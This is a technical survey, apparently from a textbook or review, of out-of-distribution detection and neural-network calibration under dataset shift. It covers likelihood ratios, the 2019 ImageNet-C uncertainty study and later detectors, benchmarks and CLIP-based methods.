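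A competing explanation, based on typical sets, applies even if nothing is wrong with the model. In high dimensions, samples from a distribution usually do not come from the region where its density is highest. For 3,072 independent standard normal variables, the density is highest where all of them are zero, but a random draw almost always lies at a distance of about $\sqrt{3072}$, or 55, from that point. The density at zero is about $e^{1536}$ times greater than at a typical draw, but the region around zero is so small that draws almost never land there. Samples come instead from the typical set, a thin shell where density and volume balance, so high likelihood is not evidence that an input resembles the training data.

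Nalisnick and colleagues' result for images of a single uniform colour fits this account well. These images look nothing like CIFAR-10 photographs, yet they had the highest likelihood the team found under the CIFAR-10 model, at 0.59 bits per dimension.

The two explanations are compatible, but they suggest different remedies. If typical sets are the main issue, a detector should reject inputs whose likelihood is either unusually high or unusually low. That would catch the house-number images, but it cannot work where familiar and unfamiliar inputs have similar likelihoods. If low-level statistics are the main issue, the score should remove their influence.

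### Likelihood ratios

Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019) chose the second remedy in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They assumed that each input combines a background, such as the black area around a digit, with a meaningful part, and that its likelihood is the product of the likelihoods of these parts: $p(x) = p(x_B)\,p(x_S)$. For a PixelCNN++ trained on images of clothing, the likelihood of an image had a correlation of 0.85 with its share of black pixels. MNIST digits have a lot of black background, which explains their high likelihoods.

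To cancel the background, they trained a second model on damaged copies of the training data. Each pixel value changes at random with a fixed probability, usually between 10% and 20%, which destroys shapes but preserves overall statistics. The score is the difference between the two models' log-likelihoods:

$$\mathrm{LLR}(x) = \log \frac{p_\theta(x)}{p_{\theta_0}(x)} \approx \log p_\theta(x_S) - \log p_{\theta_0}(x_S)$$

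Here $\theta$ is the ordinary model and $\theta_0$ the background model. The approximation holds if both models describe the background equally well. Suppose a shirt has log-likelihoods of −2,900 under the ordinary model and −3,200 under the background model, and a digit has −1,800 under both. The digit has the higher likelihood under the ordinary model, but the log-likelihood ratio is 300 for the shirt and 0 for the digit.

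For models trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on detecting house numbers, the ratio raised the AUROC from 9.5% to 93.1%. Ren and colleagues also built a harder test from the DNA of bacteria, since biologists keep discovering new classes of them. Their models learned ten classes known before 2011 and had to detect 60 discovered after 2016, from fragments of 250 letters. The likelihood of a fragment depended heavily on the proportion of Gs and Cs in it, which varies widely among bacteria and is not specific to the known classes. The table compares AUROCs on clothing and on DNA.

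| Method | Clothing against digits | Known against new bacteria |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 8.9% | 62.6% |
| MSP | 73.4% | 63.4% |
| Ensemble of 20 classifiers | 85.7% | 69.5% |
| Classifier trained to be uncertain on damaged inputs | 90.4% | 66.9% |
| Likelihood ratio | 99.4% | 75.5% |

The fourth method is outlier exposure with synthetic outliers, made by randomly corrupting data in the same way as for the background model's training. The likelihood ratio performed better on both tasks. Ren and colleagues did not compare their method with exposure to real outliers, because their own models do not train on them. They did use some real outliers for tuning, including bacteria discovered between 2011 and 2016, but they report that simulated outliers can be used instead.

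Outlier exposure can also improve a density model. Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned PixelCNN++ to give tiny images a lower likelihood than CIFAR-10 images by a fixed margin. Its AUROC for detecting images of house numbers rose from 15.8% to 75.8%, and for CIFAR-100 from 52.4% to 68.5%. Their classifier with outlier exposure reached 98.4% and 93.3% on the same two tests, so there was little reason to prefer the density model when labels were available.

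Inputs that resembled the training data remained the main difficulty for likelihood ratios too. Ren and colleagues measured the genetic distance from each new class of bacteria to its nearest known class and found that this distance had a correlation of 0.57 with the AUROC, so close relatives of the known bacteria were generally the hardest to detect.

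## The 2019 test of uncertainty under dataset shift

By 2019 researchers had several ways to estimate a network's uncertainty, but they had compared them mostly on two kinds of test data. Studies of calibration used new examples from the same source as the training set, and studies of detection used examples from a different dataset. In practice, many inputs fall between the two because a lens becomes blurry or a sensor degrades. The network can still answer correctly on these inputs, but it makes more mistakes. Ovadia and colleagues, a team from Google Research and DeepMind, compared seven methods on this kind of shifted data in what they believed was the first large study of its kind.

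### Why familiar test data could not answer the question

Guo and colleagues had shown in 2017 that temperature scaling removes most of the calibration error on clean CIFAR-100 images. That result does not establish how confident the network will be on degraded images. Training and temperature scaling both fit it to clean images, and neither does much to control its confidence on blurred ones.

Tests on foreign datasets leave the same gap because their inputs have no correct label. When a digit classifier is given a letter, researchers can check that its confidence falls but not whether it falls by the right amount. Under covariate shift, every input still has a correct label, so researchers can measure calibration. If blur lowers a network's accuracy from 90% to 60%, its average confidence should also fall to about 60%. The expected calibration error (ECE) could then stay close to zero,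 and a user could rely on the stated confidence even as the predictions became worse.

A user with enough labelled examples from the shifted data could measure the mismatch and correct it, but a shift may occur without warning or labels. Ovadia and colleagues give the example of an online service whose data change with the time of day, the season or popular trends. In a January 2020 blog post, Jasper Snoek and Zachary Nado, two members of the team, also point to networks that detect pneumonia in chest X-rays, whose accuracy varied widely between hospitals that were not in the training data, partly because the hospitals took the images in subtly different ways.

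### Damaging images by degrees

The test needed inputs that differed from the training data by controlled amounts but kept their labels. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) had just published such a collection, ImageNet-C, in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. It contains ImageNet's validation photographs altered by 15 kinds of artificial corruption, each at five levels of severity.

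| Group | Corruptions | What some of them imitate |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse | low light, bit errors |
| Blur | defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom | poor focus, a moving camera |
| Weather | snow, frost, fog, brightness | ice on a lens, changing daylight |
| Digital | contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation, JPEG compression | enlarging a small image, saving space |

Hendrycks and Dietterich asked researchers not to train on these corruptions, since the purpose was to test networks on corruptions absent from their training data. They supplied four extra types for use during development, and a CIFAR-10 version of the whole collection.

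Their own study measured classification errors. For corruption $c$, they added up a network's error rates $E_{s,c}$ over the five severities $s$ and divided the total by that of AlexNet, the older network that Nguyen and colleagues had fooled:

$$\text{CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

ResNet-50, a 50-layer network, had an average score of 76.7%, so it made about three quarters as many errors as AlexNet on corrupted images. But its error rate on clean images was also much lower, 23.9% against 43.5%. Counting only the errors that corruption added, ResNet-50 did slightly worse, at 105% of AlexNet's figure. Years of progress on clean photographs had therefore done little to reduce the harm from corruption. Ovadia and colleagues used the same kind of images to test whether the networks' confidence fell along with their accuracy.

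### Seven methods and six datasets

All seven methods output class probabilities but compute them differently. The resource requirements below are multiples of those for one ordinary network, where $k$ is the number of random passes.

| Method | Source of the probabilities | Compute per prediction | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain softmax | one trained network | 1 | 1 |
| Temperature scaling | the same network, with its temperature fitted on clean held-out data | 1 | 1 |
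| Monte Carlo dropout | average over $k$ passes with random units off | $k$ | 1 |
| Deep ensemble | average over ten separate networks | 10 | 10 |
| Variational inference | average over $k$ passes with randomly drawn weights | $k$ | 2 |
| Last-layer dropout | dropout just before the last layer only | slightly over 1 | 1 |
| Last-layer variational inference | random weights in the last layer only | slightly over 1 | slightly over 1 |

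Variational inference here learns a separate normal distribution for each weight, so the network stores a mean and a spread for each one and doubles in size. For CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the methods that use random passes averaged the predictions from 128 passes, so variational inference and full dropout took far more computation per prediction than the ensemble.

The study covered images, text, advertising records and DNA. For most of these data, Ovadia and colleagues prepared a shifted test set, an entirely out-of-distribution one, or both.

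| Training data | Shifted test data | Foreign test data |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | rotated or displaced digits | letters |
| CIFAR-10 | 16 corruptions at five strengths | house numbers |
| ImageNet | 16 corruptions at five strengths | none |
| Posts from ten newsgroups | posts from ten other newsgroups | sentences from a general text collection |
| 37 million advertising records | records with randomly replaced categories | none |
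| DNA from ten classes of bacteria | none | DNA from 60 classes discovered later |

The "shifted" newsgroup posts belong to subjects outside the classifier's ten, so by the definitions used here they are a semantic shift. The shifted images and advertising records are covariate shifts. The advertising task comes from a contest run by Criteo, and the network predicts whether someone will click on an advertisement. Each record has 26 categorical entries, and Ovadia and colleagues gave each entry a set probability of being replaced with a random value. This roughly imitates categories that appear and disappear over time.

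The team chose each method's settings by its log-likelihood on clean held-out data, except on ImageNet, where it did not run this search. No method was therefore tuned to the corruptions. One member of the team, Balaji Lakshminarayanan, had helped invent deep ensembles, which was a reason for others to check the results. They could do so because the team released its code and all the models' predictions.

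### Calibration on corrupted images

The study tested each image network on 80 corrupted copies of its test set, made by applying 16 types of corruption at five strengths, and measured the ECE on each copy. The median and upper quartile below summarise those 80 values.

| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain softmax | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
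| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |
| Variational inference | 0.064 | 0.187 | not run | not run |
| Last-layer dropout | 0.136 | 0.292 | 0.071 | 0.123 |
| Last-layer variational inference | 0.135 | 0.275 | 0.106 | 0.148 |

Accuracy and calibration both worsened for every method as the damage increased. The networks' confidence fell somewhat, but less than their accuracy, and the January 2020 post describes them as becoming "confidently wrong". Ensembles kept the highest accuracy under shift and had by far the lowest upper-quartile ECE on both datasets.

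The ensembles' advantage appeared mainly on heavily damaged images. On CIFAR-10, Monte Carlo dropout had a slightly lower median ECE than the ensemble, and temperature scaling had a lower ECE at the lower quartile (0.022 against 0.031). Tests on only clean or lightly damaged images would have shown little reason to use ten networks.

An ECE of 0.288 means that confidence and accuracy differ by almost 29 percentage points on average. Suppose a plain CIFAR-10 network labels 1,000 damaged photographs with an average confidence of 85% and is overconfident at every level of confidence. A user who trusts that confidence would expect 150 errors, but the network would make 438. Under the same assumptions, the ensemble would make 260 errors at its upper-quartile ECE of 0.110.

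The right correction to the plain network's confidence depends on the kind and strength of the damage, which the user may not know. Subtracting 29 points from every prediction would make the network badly underconfident on the least affected quarter of the damaged copies, where its ECE was at most 0.057.

### Good calibration with worse predictions

ECE measures only whether the probabilities match the accuracy, so Ovadia and colleagues also reported the Brier score. They used a standard way of dividing it into three parts:

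$$\text{Brier} = \text{uncertainty} - \text{resolution} + \text{reliability}$$

The uncertainty part depends only on how common each class is, so it is the same for all methods. Resolution measures how far a method's predictions depart informatively from those frequencies, and higher is better. Reliability measures miscalibration, so lower is better despite the name. A network can therefore become better calibrated and still get a worse Brier score if its predictions become less informative.

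Monte Carlo dropout on ImageNet seems to be such a case. Its median ECE was less than half that of plain softmax, but its median Brier score was worse, at 0.754 compared with 0.733 for plain softmax and 0.667 for the ensemble. These Brier scores use the undivided scale introduced earlier, on which assigning equal probability to all 1,000 classes would score 0.999. The lack of a search for good settings on ImageNet may have contributed, and a reviewer asked for better tuning of the dropout models in one of the reviews published alongside the paper (NeurIPS, 2019).

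On CIFAR-10, dropout improved both measures, but it improved the Brier score less than the ensemble did. The upper-quartile Brier scores were 0.747 for plain softmax, 0.633 for dropout and 0.572 for the ensemble. Giving each of the ten classes a probability of 10% would score 0.90, so the plain network was not much better than a uniform guess on the most damaged images.

Using dropout only before the last layer saves almost all the extra computation, but it hardly changed calibration on CIFAR-10. This is probably because every pass shares the same internal representation of the image, so varying the last layer does not reveal when blur has distorted that representation. On ImageNet, last-layer dropout did about as well as temperature scaling.

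### When temperature scaling helped and when it did harm

Temperature scaling lowered the ECE and the Brier score at all three quartiles on both image datasets. The January 2020 post's claim that it "often made things worse" on shifted data is stronger than these results support. Temperature scaling helped on damaged photographs, but it helped much less as the damage increased.

Temperature scaling can leave a network overconfident under shift because it applies the same correction to every input. Suppose two classes have logits 3 apart, which gives a confidence of 95%. If such predictions are right 88% of the time on clean validation images, a temperature of 1.5 narrows the gap to 2 and lowers the confidence to the correct 88%. If predictions with the same logits are right only 65% of the time on blurred images, the confidence is still 88% because the temperature is still 1.5.

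Temperature scaling did worse than no scaling on the advertising data. The table gives quartiles over all levels of shift, and lower values are better throughout.

| Method | Brier, median | Brier, upper quartile | ECE, median | ECE, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain softmax | 0.385 | 0.409 | 0.097 | 0.135 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.391 | 0.416 | 0.113 | 0.149 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.373 | 0.393 | 0.085 | 0.116 |
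| Deep ensemble | 0.366 | 0.395 | 0.100 | 0.141 |

One possible cause is a fitted temperature below 1. If a network is slightly underconfident on clean data, temperature scaling raises its confidence, which worsens calibration once shift has made the network overconfident.

The case for ensembles is also weaker on the advertising data. Ensembles had the best Brier score at most levels of shift, but their ECE was slightly worse than that of plain softmax at both the median and the upper quartile. When the probability of replacing a category exceeded 60%, Monte Carlo dropout had a better Brier score too. The ensemble's resolution fell faster than any other method's, so its predictions lost their information soonest, while dropout's resolution and reliability worsened more slowly.

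All these scores under strong shift are poor in absolute terms. About a quarter of the records end in a click, so predicting a 25% chance of a click for every record would give a Brier score of about 0.38. Plain softmax did slightly worse than that at the median, and all four methods did worse at the upper quartile.

### Variational inference beyond handwritten digits

The methods ranked differently on MNIST. Variational inference had the lowest accuracy on ordinary digits, but the best Brier score by a wide margin once the digits were moved far enough from their normal position. It was less confident in general and made far fewer high-confidence errors. Most of the other methods gave high-confidence answers even when shown letters.

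Researchers had often tried out new methods on MNIST because networks train on it quickly, but this can be misleading. In the 2019 test, the ranking of methods on MNIST did not carry over to the other datasets. Variational inference still had the second-best upper-quartile Brier score on CIFAR-10, at 0.604, but only after Ovadia and colleagues had changed the network considerably. They gave random weights to just one layer in each block, removed batch normalisation and tuned the starting values carefully. They could not get variational inference to work on ImageNet or with the LSTM network they used for newsgroup posts.

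It also failed on the advertising data. Its Brier score was 0.512 at all three quartiles, so the strength of the shift made no visible difference. A model that predicts "no click" with near certainty for every record would score about the same. Two NeurIPS reviewers asked why the method performed best on MNIST but not elsewhere, and the published paper reports the pattern without explaining it.

### Several networks against one larger network

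An ensemble of ten networks has ten times as many weights as one network, and a NeurIPS reviewer asked whether the extra weights alone explained its success. To test this, Ovadia and colleagues trained plain and dropout networks with twice as many filters per layer on CIFAR-10. At medium and high levels of shift, the wider networks were no more accurate or better calibrated than the originals.

Doubling the filters gives a network about four times as many weights, which is fewer than an ensemble of ten has but close to the number in an ensemble of five. Five members already gave most of the gain, and larger ensembles, of up to 50 networks, improved on that by less and less. The benefit therefore seems to come from averaging networks that make different mistakes, which fits the earlier finding that separate random starts lead to different solutions.

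### New subjects and new bacteria

The methods ranked somewhat differently on inputs from unknown classes than on damaged images. When the CIFAR-10 networks were tested on images of house numbers, temperature scaling produced the highest entropy of any method, although ensembles and dropout were better calibrated on damaged photographs. A method can therefore respond well to unknown classes and still be poorly calibrated on damaged images of familiar objects.

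The newsgroup classifier labeled 95.5% of ordinary posts correctly. On posts about new subjects, only the ensemble's predictions were consistently less confident, and temperature scaling hardly raised the uncertainty. The two last-layer methods did worse than plain softmax, especially on sentences from the general text collection, where they gave their wrong answers higher confidence.

The bacterial DNA came from the dataset of Ren and colleagues, who cite estimates that 60% to 80% of genomic sequences belong to bacteria still unknown to science. Ovadia and colleagues mixed DNA from known and unknown classes and looked at the predictions made with at least 90% confidence. If those confidence levels were accurate, at least 90% of the predictions would have been correct, but even with the ensemble, the best method, fewer than 65% were.

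The classifiers correctly labeled about 80% of sequences from known classes, so some of their errors were on known classes. Still, the task used no artificially corrupted data, and accuracy was low even when confidence was high, which shows that ensembles did not solve the problem of new classes.

### From artificial damage to natural shifts

All the covariate shifts in the study were artificial, and it is unclear how well they represent the changes that occur when a network is in use. The genomic test is natural, but it involves new classes. Later evidence is indirect because it concerns accuracy, not calibration. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) compared many networks and found no single artificial shift that correlated highly with all the natural ones, although brightness changes and some kinds of blur did better than others. *Using Synthetic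 Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021) likewise found that some selections of corruptions predict natural robustness much better than others.

A fixed list of corruptions also becomes easier to prepare for, because many methods for making networks more robust alter the training images, and some of these alterations resemble the test corruptions. *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (2021) tested such networks on a new set of corruptions, and their errors increased by amounts that depended on the training method. Two of the broader methods still beat ordinary training, so some of the progress carried over to the new corruptions. In training, Ovadia and colleagues only cropped and mirrored their photographs, so their results do not have this weakness.

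In *Shifts* (2021), Malinin, Band and colleagues addressed the shortage of standard test data by collecting real distributional shifts across several large tasks. Researchers nevertheless kept using the artificial corruptions. *Improving model calibration with accuracy versus uncertainty optimization* (2020) repeated the test with the same 80 combinations, and Google's *Baselines for Uncertainty and Robustness in Deep Learning* (2021) merged the benchmark into a larger one with 19 methods and nine datasets. In *Quantile Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration* (2026), calibration error on corrupted CIFAR-100 images still rises with the severity of the corruption for every method tested, including the one the paper proposes.

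### Detectors, exact Bayesian methods and pretrained networks

Ovadia and colleagues deliberately left out ODIN, density models and other systems built to detect OOD inputs. Some of these need OOD examples for training or tuning, and the team thought it would be difficult to compare them fairly with methods that use only in-distribution data. The study therefore does not show whether a single network with a separate detector would serve a user better than an ensemble. It also used at most one completely OOD dataset per task, and a NeurIPS reviewer asked whether OOD images closer to the training data would have changed the methods' ranking.

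Another reviewer argued that exact Bayesian inference should not degrade in this way, which would mean that the approximations were the cause. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues had already doubted this in 2016. The comparison does not show which view is right, because every Bayesian method in it was approximate.

The networks in the study also learned only from the dataset for their own task. Many later image models were first trained on very large web collections, which already contain blurred, noisy and heavily compressed pictures. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue that most ImageNet-C corruptions are no longer out-of-distribution for such models. They easily found pictures with the same kinds of damage in LAION, one such collection. They also built a test set with six deliberately strange distortions, such as rebuilding a photograph as a mosaic of other pictures. On a standard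 measure of distance between image collections, LAION is about 40 from ImageNet-C and about 70 from the new test set.

A good score on ImageNet-C may thus mean that a model is robust to unfamiliar corruptions, or that it was trained on similar ones. Li and colleagues measured accuracy, not confidence, but the same doubt applies to calibration, since a web-trained model may stay well calibrated on blurred photographs only because its training data included similar images. Pretraining has not eliminated calibration error under shift in every field. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found that temperature scaling on clean data left this error almost unchanged in satellite-image models, while ensembles helped only in part. The advantage of ensembles is also in some dispute, as *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) cites evidence that they are not always better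 calibrated than their individual members.

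## Out-of-distribution detectors and their benchmarks, 2018 to 2026

The detectors that Ovadia and colleagues left out only have to score familiar inputs above unfamiliar ones. After ODIN, much of the work on these detectors went into finding better post-hoc scores for a single trained network. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) lists about twenty such scores. Most use either the logits or the features, which are the numbers in the last layer before the logits.

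### Distances, energies and neighbours

A classifier learns features that gather each class into a cluster, so an input far from every cluster is suspect. Kimin Lee and three co-authors (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, measured this with the Mahalanobis distance. Let $h(x)$ be the feature vector of input $x$. They computed the mean $\mu_c$ of the features of each class $c$ and one covariance matrix $\Sigma$ for all classes, and scored an input by

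$$s(x) = -\min_c\, \big(h(x)-\mu_c\big)^{\top} \Sigma^{-1} \big(h(x)-\mu_c\big)$$

The inverse covariance gives more weight to directions in which familiar features hardly vary. If the variance is 100 in one direction and 1 in another, a displacement of 10 adds 1 to the squared distance in the first direction and 100 in the second. Lee and his co-authors justified the Gaussian shape by the known result that Bayes' rule gives class probabilities of the same form as a softmax layer when the features of each class follow a normal distribution with a common covariance. The converse does not hold, so a working softmax layer does not prove that the features are Gaussian.

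Weitang Liu and three co-authors (2020) returned to the logits in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*. The softmax discards the overall level of the logits, which is why 6, 2 and 1 gave the same probabilities as −4, −8 and −9 in the earlier example. The energy score keeps that level:

$$E(x) = -T \log \sum_{k=1}^{K} \exp(z_k/T)$$

At $T=1$, the two sets of logits have energies of −6.02 and 3.98. Familiar inputs tend to have low energy, so a detector would reject the second input first. The theoretical argument for the score treats the classifier as defining a density proportional to $\exp(-E(x))$, under which inputs with lower energy are more probable. But ordinary training does not fit this density to the data, since adding the same amount to all of an input's logits changes its energy but not the training loss. The evidence for the score is therefore mainly empirical. On a CIFAR-10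 network, Liu et al. reported that its average FPR95 was 18 percentage points lower than that of MSP.

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, Yiyou Sun and three co-authors (2022) dropped the Gaussian assumption. They scaled every feature vector to length 1, stored those of the training set, and used the distance from a new input to its $k$-th nearest stored neighbour:

$$s(x) = -\big\| u(x) - u_{(k)} \big\|, \qquad u(x) = \frac{h(x)}{\|h(x)\|}$$

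This works for clusters of any shape, and using the $k$-th neighbour instead of the first limits the influence of a single odd training example. However, it requires storing the training points and searching them at every prediction. In *CORE*, Yang, Kim and Bahk (2026) also point to "hubness", in which a few stored points in a high-dimensional space become near neighbours of very many others, so unfamiliar inputs can look close to the training data.

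ViM, which Haoqi Wang and three co-authors proposed in 2022, combines features and logits. It finds the directions in which the training features vary most and measures the length $r(x)$ of whatever part of a new feature vector lies outside them. A constant $\alpha$ brings this length to the scale of the top logits, and ViM then treats $\alpha r(x)$ as the logit of an extra class, "something else". The probability of that class ranks inputs in the same order as

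$$\alpha\, r(x) + E(x)$$

where $E$ is the energy at $T=1$ and a higher value is more suspicious. An input can therefore arouse suspicion through unusual features, through low logits, or through a moderate amount of both.

### Test images that contained the known classes

Researchers ranked these detectors on a few standard test sets, some of which were faulty. *In or Out? Fixing ImageNet Out-of-Distribution Detection Evaluation* (2023), by Julian Bitterwolf, Maximilian Müller and Matthias Hein, examined test images meant to be unfamiliar to ImageNet classifiers. In some sets, more than half of the images contained an object from one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

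If half of the supposedly unfamiliar images are really familiar, a perfect detector will accept 95% of that half, which gives it an FPR95 of 47.5% and an AUROC of 75%. A worse detector that rejects familiar objects in unusual settings may score higher. Bitterwolf and his co-authors therefore built NINCO (short for "no ImageNet class objects"), with 5,879 images from 64 classes, and checked each image for objects from the known classes.

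A second difficulty was that papers used different networks, datasets and settings. *OpenOOD* (2022) brought 35 methods into one code base and gave near-OOD and far-OOD fixed definitions. Its near-OOD sets differ from the training data only by semantic shift, while its far-OOD sets also have an obvious covariate shift. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) extended the comparison to nearly 40 methods on the full ImageNet. *Likelihood-Aware Semantic Alignment for Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) lists the near-OOD sets for ImageNet as NINCO and SSB-hard, and the far-OOD sets as iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O.

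The newer version also tests "full-spectrum" detection, in which a detector must accept corrupted, restyled and newly collected pictures of the known classes, as well as the usual ones, and still reject new classes. Every current approach did much worse on this than on the standard test, although training on altered images helped on both.

William Yang, Byron Zhang and Olga Russakovsky (2024) found the likely reason in *ImageNet-OOD*. Detectors responded more strongly to covariate shift than to semantic shift. The paper's test set has 31,807 images from 637 classes in the larger ImageNet collection that do not overlap in meaning with the standard 1,000. These images come from the same source as the training data, which keeps differences in style as small as possible. On new classes alone, the newer algorithms had almost no advantage over MSP. This agrees with Hsu and colleagues' 2020 results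 on sketches and photographs.

### What pretraining changed

Larger gains on near OOD came from changing the network. In *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), Stanislav Fort, Jie Ren and Balaji Lakshminarayanan took vision transformers pretrained on ImageNet-21k, which has about 21,000 classes, and fine-tuned them on CIFAR-100. With CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar data, the AUROC rose from a previous best of about 85% to more than 96%. It reached 98.7% when training also included one image from each unfamiliar class, a minimal form of outlier exposure.

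They also pretrained a transformer on bacterial DNA and improved the AUROC for detecting new classes of bacteria from 66% to 77%. This gain is less impressive given that Ren and colleagues' likelihood ratio had reached 75.5% on this kind of data in 2019.

In the image result, the network had already learned features for the classes it later had to recognise as unfamiliar, because ImageNet-21k includes cats, dogs, lorries and aeroplanes. Li and colleagues examined this problem with 54 pretrained image models in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. The AUROC of MSP on ImageNet-OOD generally rose with a model's accuracy, but for the best models pretrained on ImageNet-21k, the source of the test images, it jumped while accuracy hardly changed. Broad pretraining helps most when it has covered the "unknown" classes. That is fine for recognising common objects outside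 a short list, but the results give little evidence of how well a model detects objects that are also new to its pretraining data.

### Detection from class names alone

CLIP, a model trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions, made it possible to build a detector without training a classifier. It has one encoder for images and one for text, and training brings matching pairs close together. The user supplies the known classes as phrases such as "a photo of a tiger". The most common score, maximum concept matching (MCM), applies a softmax to the similarities between the image and the phrases:

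$$s(x) = \max_i \frac{\exp\big(\cos(I(x), T(t_i))/\tau\big)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} \exp\big(\cos(I(x), T(t_j))/\tau\big)}$$

Here $I$ and $T$ are the encoders, $t_i$ is the phrase for class $i$, and $\tau$ is a temperature. This is the 2016 baseline with similarities in place of logits.

The AUROCs below are for one mid-sized CLIP model. The first two rows come from *Mysteries of the Deep* (Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues, 2025), the last from *Vision Also You Need* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), and the rest from *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Liang, Hou and colleagues, 2025).

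| Known class names | Unfamiliar images | AUROC, MCM |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 ImageNet classes | plants (iNaturalist) | 94.6% |
| 1,000 ImageNet classes | textures | 86.2% |
| 1,000 ImageNet classes | ImageNet-OOD | 78.3% |
| 1,000 ImageNet classes | NINCO | 73.6% |
| 100 ImageNet classes | NINCO | 89.8% |
| models of car | scenes (Places) | 99.8% |

A benchmark's difficulty depends as much on the number of known classes as on the unfamiliar images. With a thousand known classes, a new object will often resemble one of them. When the known classes form a narrow group, such as car models, simple detectors leave little room for improvement. Xu and colleagues asked a multimodal language model to suggest names of unknown classes that might appear, and lowered an image's score if it matched one of them. Their best AUROC, averaged over four narrow datasets, was 99.56%, compared with 99.54% from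 using only the image's largest similarity to any known class.

The full ImageNet left more room for improvement. Meza De la Jara and colleagues averaged the MCM scores from several layers of the image encoder and cut the mean FPR95 on four far-OOD sets from 42.3% to 30.7%. But on one of the four, a collection of scenes, FPR95 rose from 37.4% to 45.6%.

"Out-of-distribution" also means something different for models like CLIP. CLIP has probably seen most of the objects in NINCO, and they count as out-of-distribution only because the user left their names off the list. In *OODBench*, Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026) argue that definitions based on unseen classes don't work for such models, because their training data have no fixed list of classes and are often secret. They propose counting an object as out-of-distribution if the model probably learned little about it in training, as with minor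 objects in the background or familiar ones in an unusual form.

### The margin over the 2016 baseline

Liang, Hou and colleagues recently compared post-hoc scores, including MSP and their own LogitGap, on near OOD. LogitGap is the average gap between the top logit and the next largest ones, usually those in the top fifth of the classes. When all the classes are included, it is the quantity $U_1$ that determines ODIN's ranking at a very high temperature. LogitGap had the best AUROC of the post-hoc scores in every row below. For CLIP, MSP and MCM are the same computation.

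| Network | Unfamiliar images | AUROC, MSP | AUROC, LogitGap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 87.2% | 88.0% |
| ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet | 88.9% | 89.7% |
| CLIP with 1,000 class names | ImageNet-OOD | 78.3% | 80.3% |
| CLIP with 1,000 class names | NINCO | 73.6% | 76.5% |

The best new score beat the baseline by one to three points in the paper that proposed it. Several better-known methods did not beat the baseline. On CIFAR-100 images, the energy score reached 86.4%, the Mahalanobis distance 83.6% and ODIN 82.2%. A threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images also accepts 77% of NINCO images with LogitGap and 80% with MCM.

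Methods that train extra components show a similar pattern. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Positive and Negative Prompt Supervision Using Large Language Models*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had language models describe what each class has and lacks, for example that a wolf has no striped fur, and trained a detector on the descriptions. With CIFAR-100 as the in-distribution data, the detector improved on the best earlier AUROC by 4.4 points when the out-of-distribution images were textures and by 1.1 points when they came from CIFAR-10.

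### Unusual features, low confidence and a different source

Li and colleagues think such small gains should be expected. A confidence score measures the network's uncertainty about which known label to assign, and a feature distance measures how far the input's features are from those of the training set. OOD detection is meant to determine whether the input came from a different distribution. The two measures often indicate this, but training a classifier doesn't guarantee that they will. For example, a network trained to separate cats from dogs need not learn what distinguishes either from an aeroplane.

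In one experiment, a network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks classified them with 95% accuracy but gave dogs almost the same features as cats. The Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the familiar images with an AUROC of 53.7%, close to guessing. A broader test used a linear classifier trained on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, an advantage no real detector could have. This "oracle" still made errors on new images in ImageNet-OOD. Even with the largest model tested, a vision transformer pretrained on internet-scale data, its AUROC was more than 5 points short of perfect.

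Irrelevant differences in the features can also hide useful ones. When Li and colleagues used the unfamiliar images to choose which feature directions to keep, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance rose by more than 10 points on average. But the directions that worked best for detecting ImageNet-OOD made textures and iNaturalist harder to detect, so one cannot determine which directions to keep from familiar data alone.

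Confidence failed to separate familiar from unfamiliar images in two ways. Some ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, so low confidence in any one label is justified even though the photograph is familiar. Scores based on the logits separated these photographs from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 60%. Networks were also as confident about striped textures as about familiar images. Over 14 models and three unfamiliar datasets, MSP had an average FPR95 of 66.5%. Larger models did better, with MSP's FPR95 on ImageNet-OOD falling from 77% for a ResNet-50 to 56% for the largest transformer.

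The same happened with text. A language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another was 96% accurate on familiar pairs, and at the usual threshold it accepted at least 95% of pairs based on image captions. The caption pairs pose the same task with the same labels, so the model should accept them if it still answers them correctly. But it also accepted between 83% and 88% of pairs from a question-answering dataset, where the task is different.

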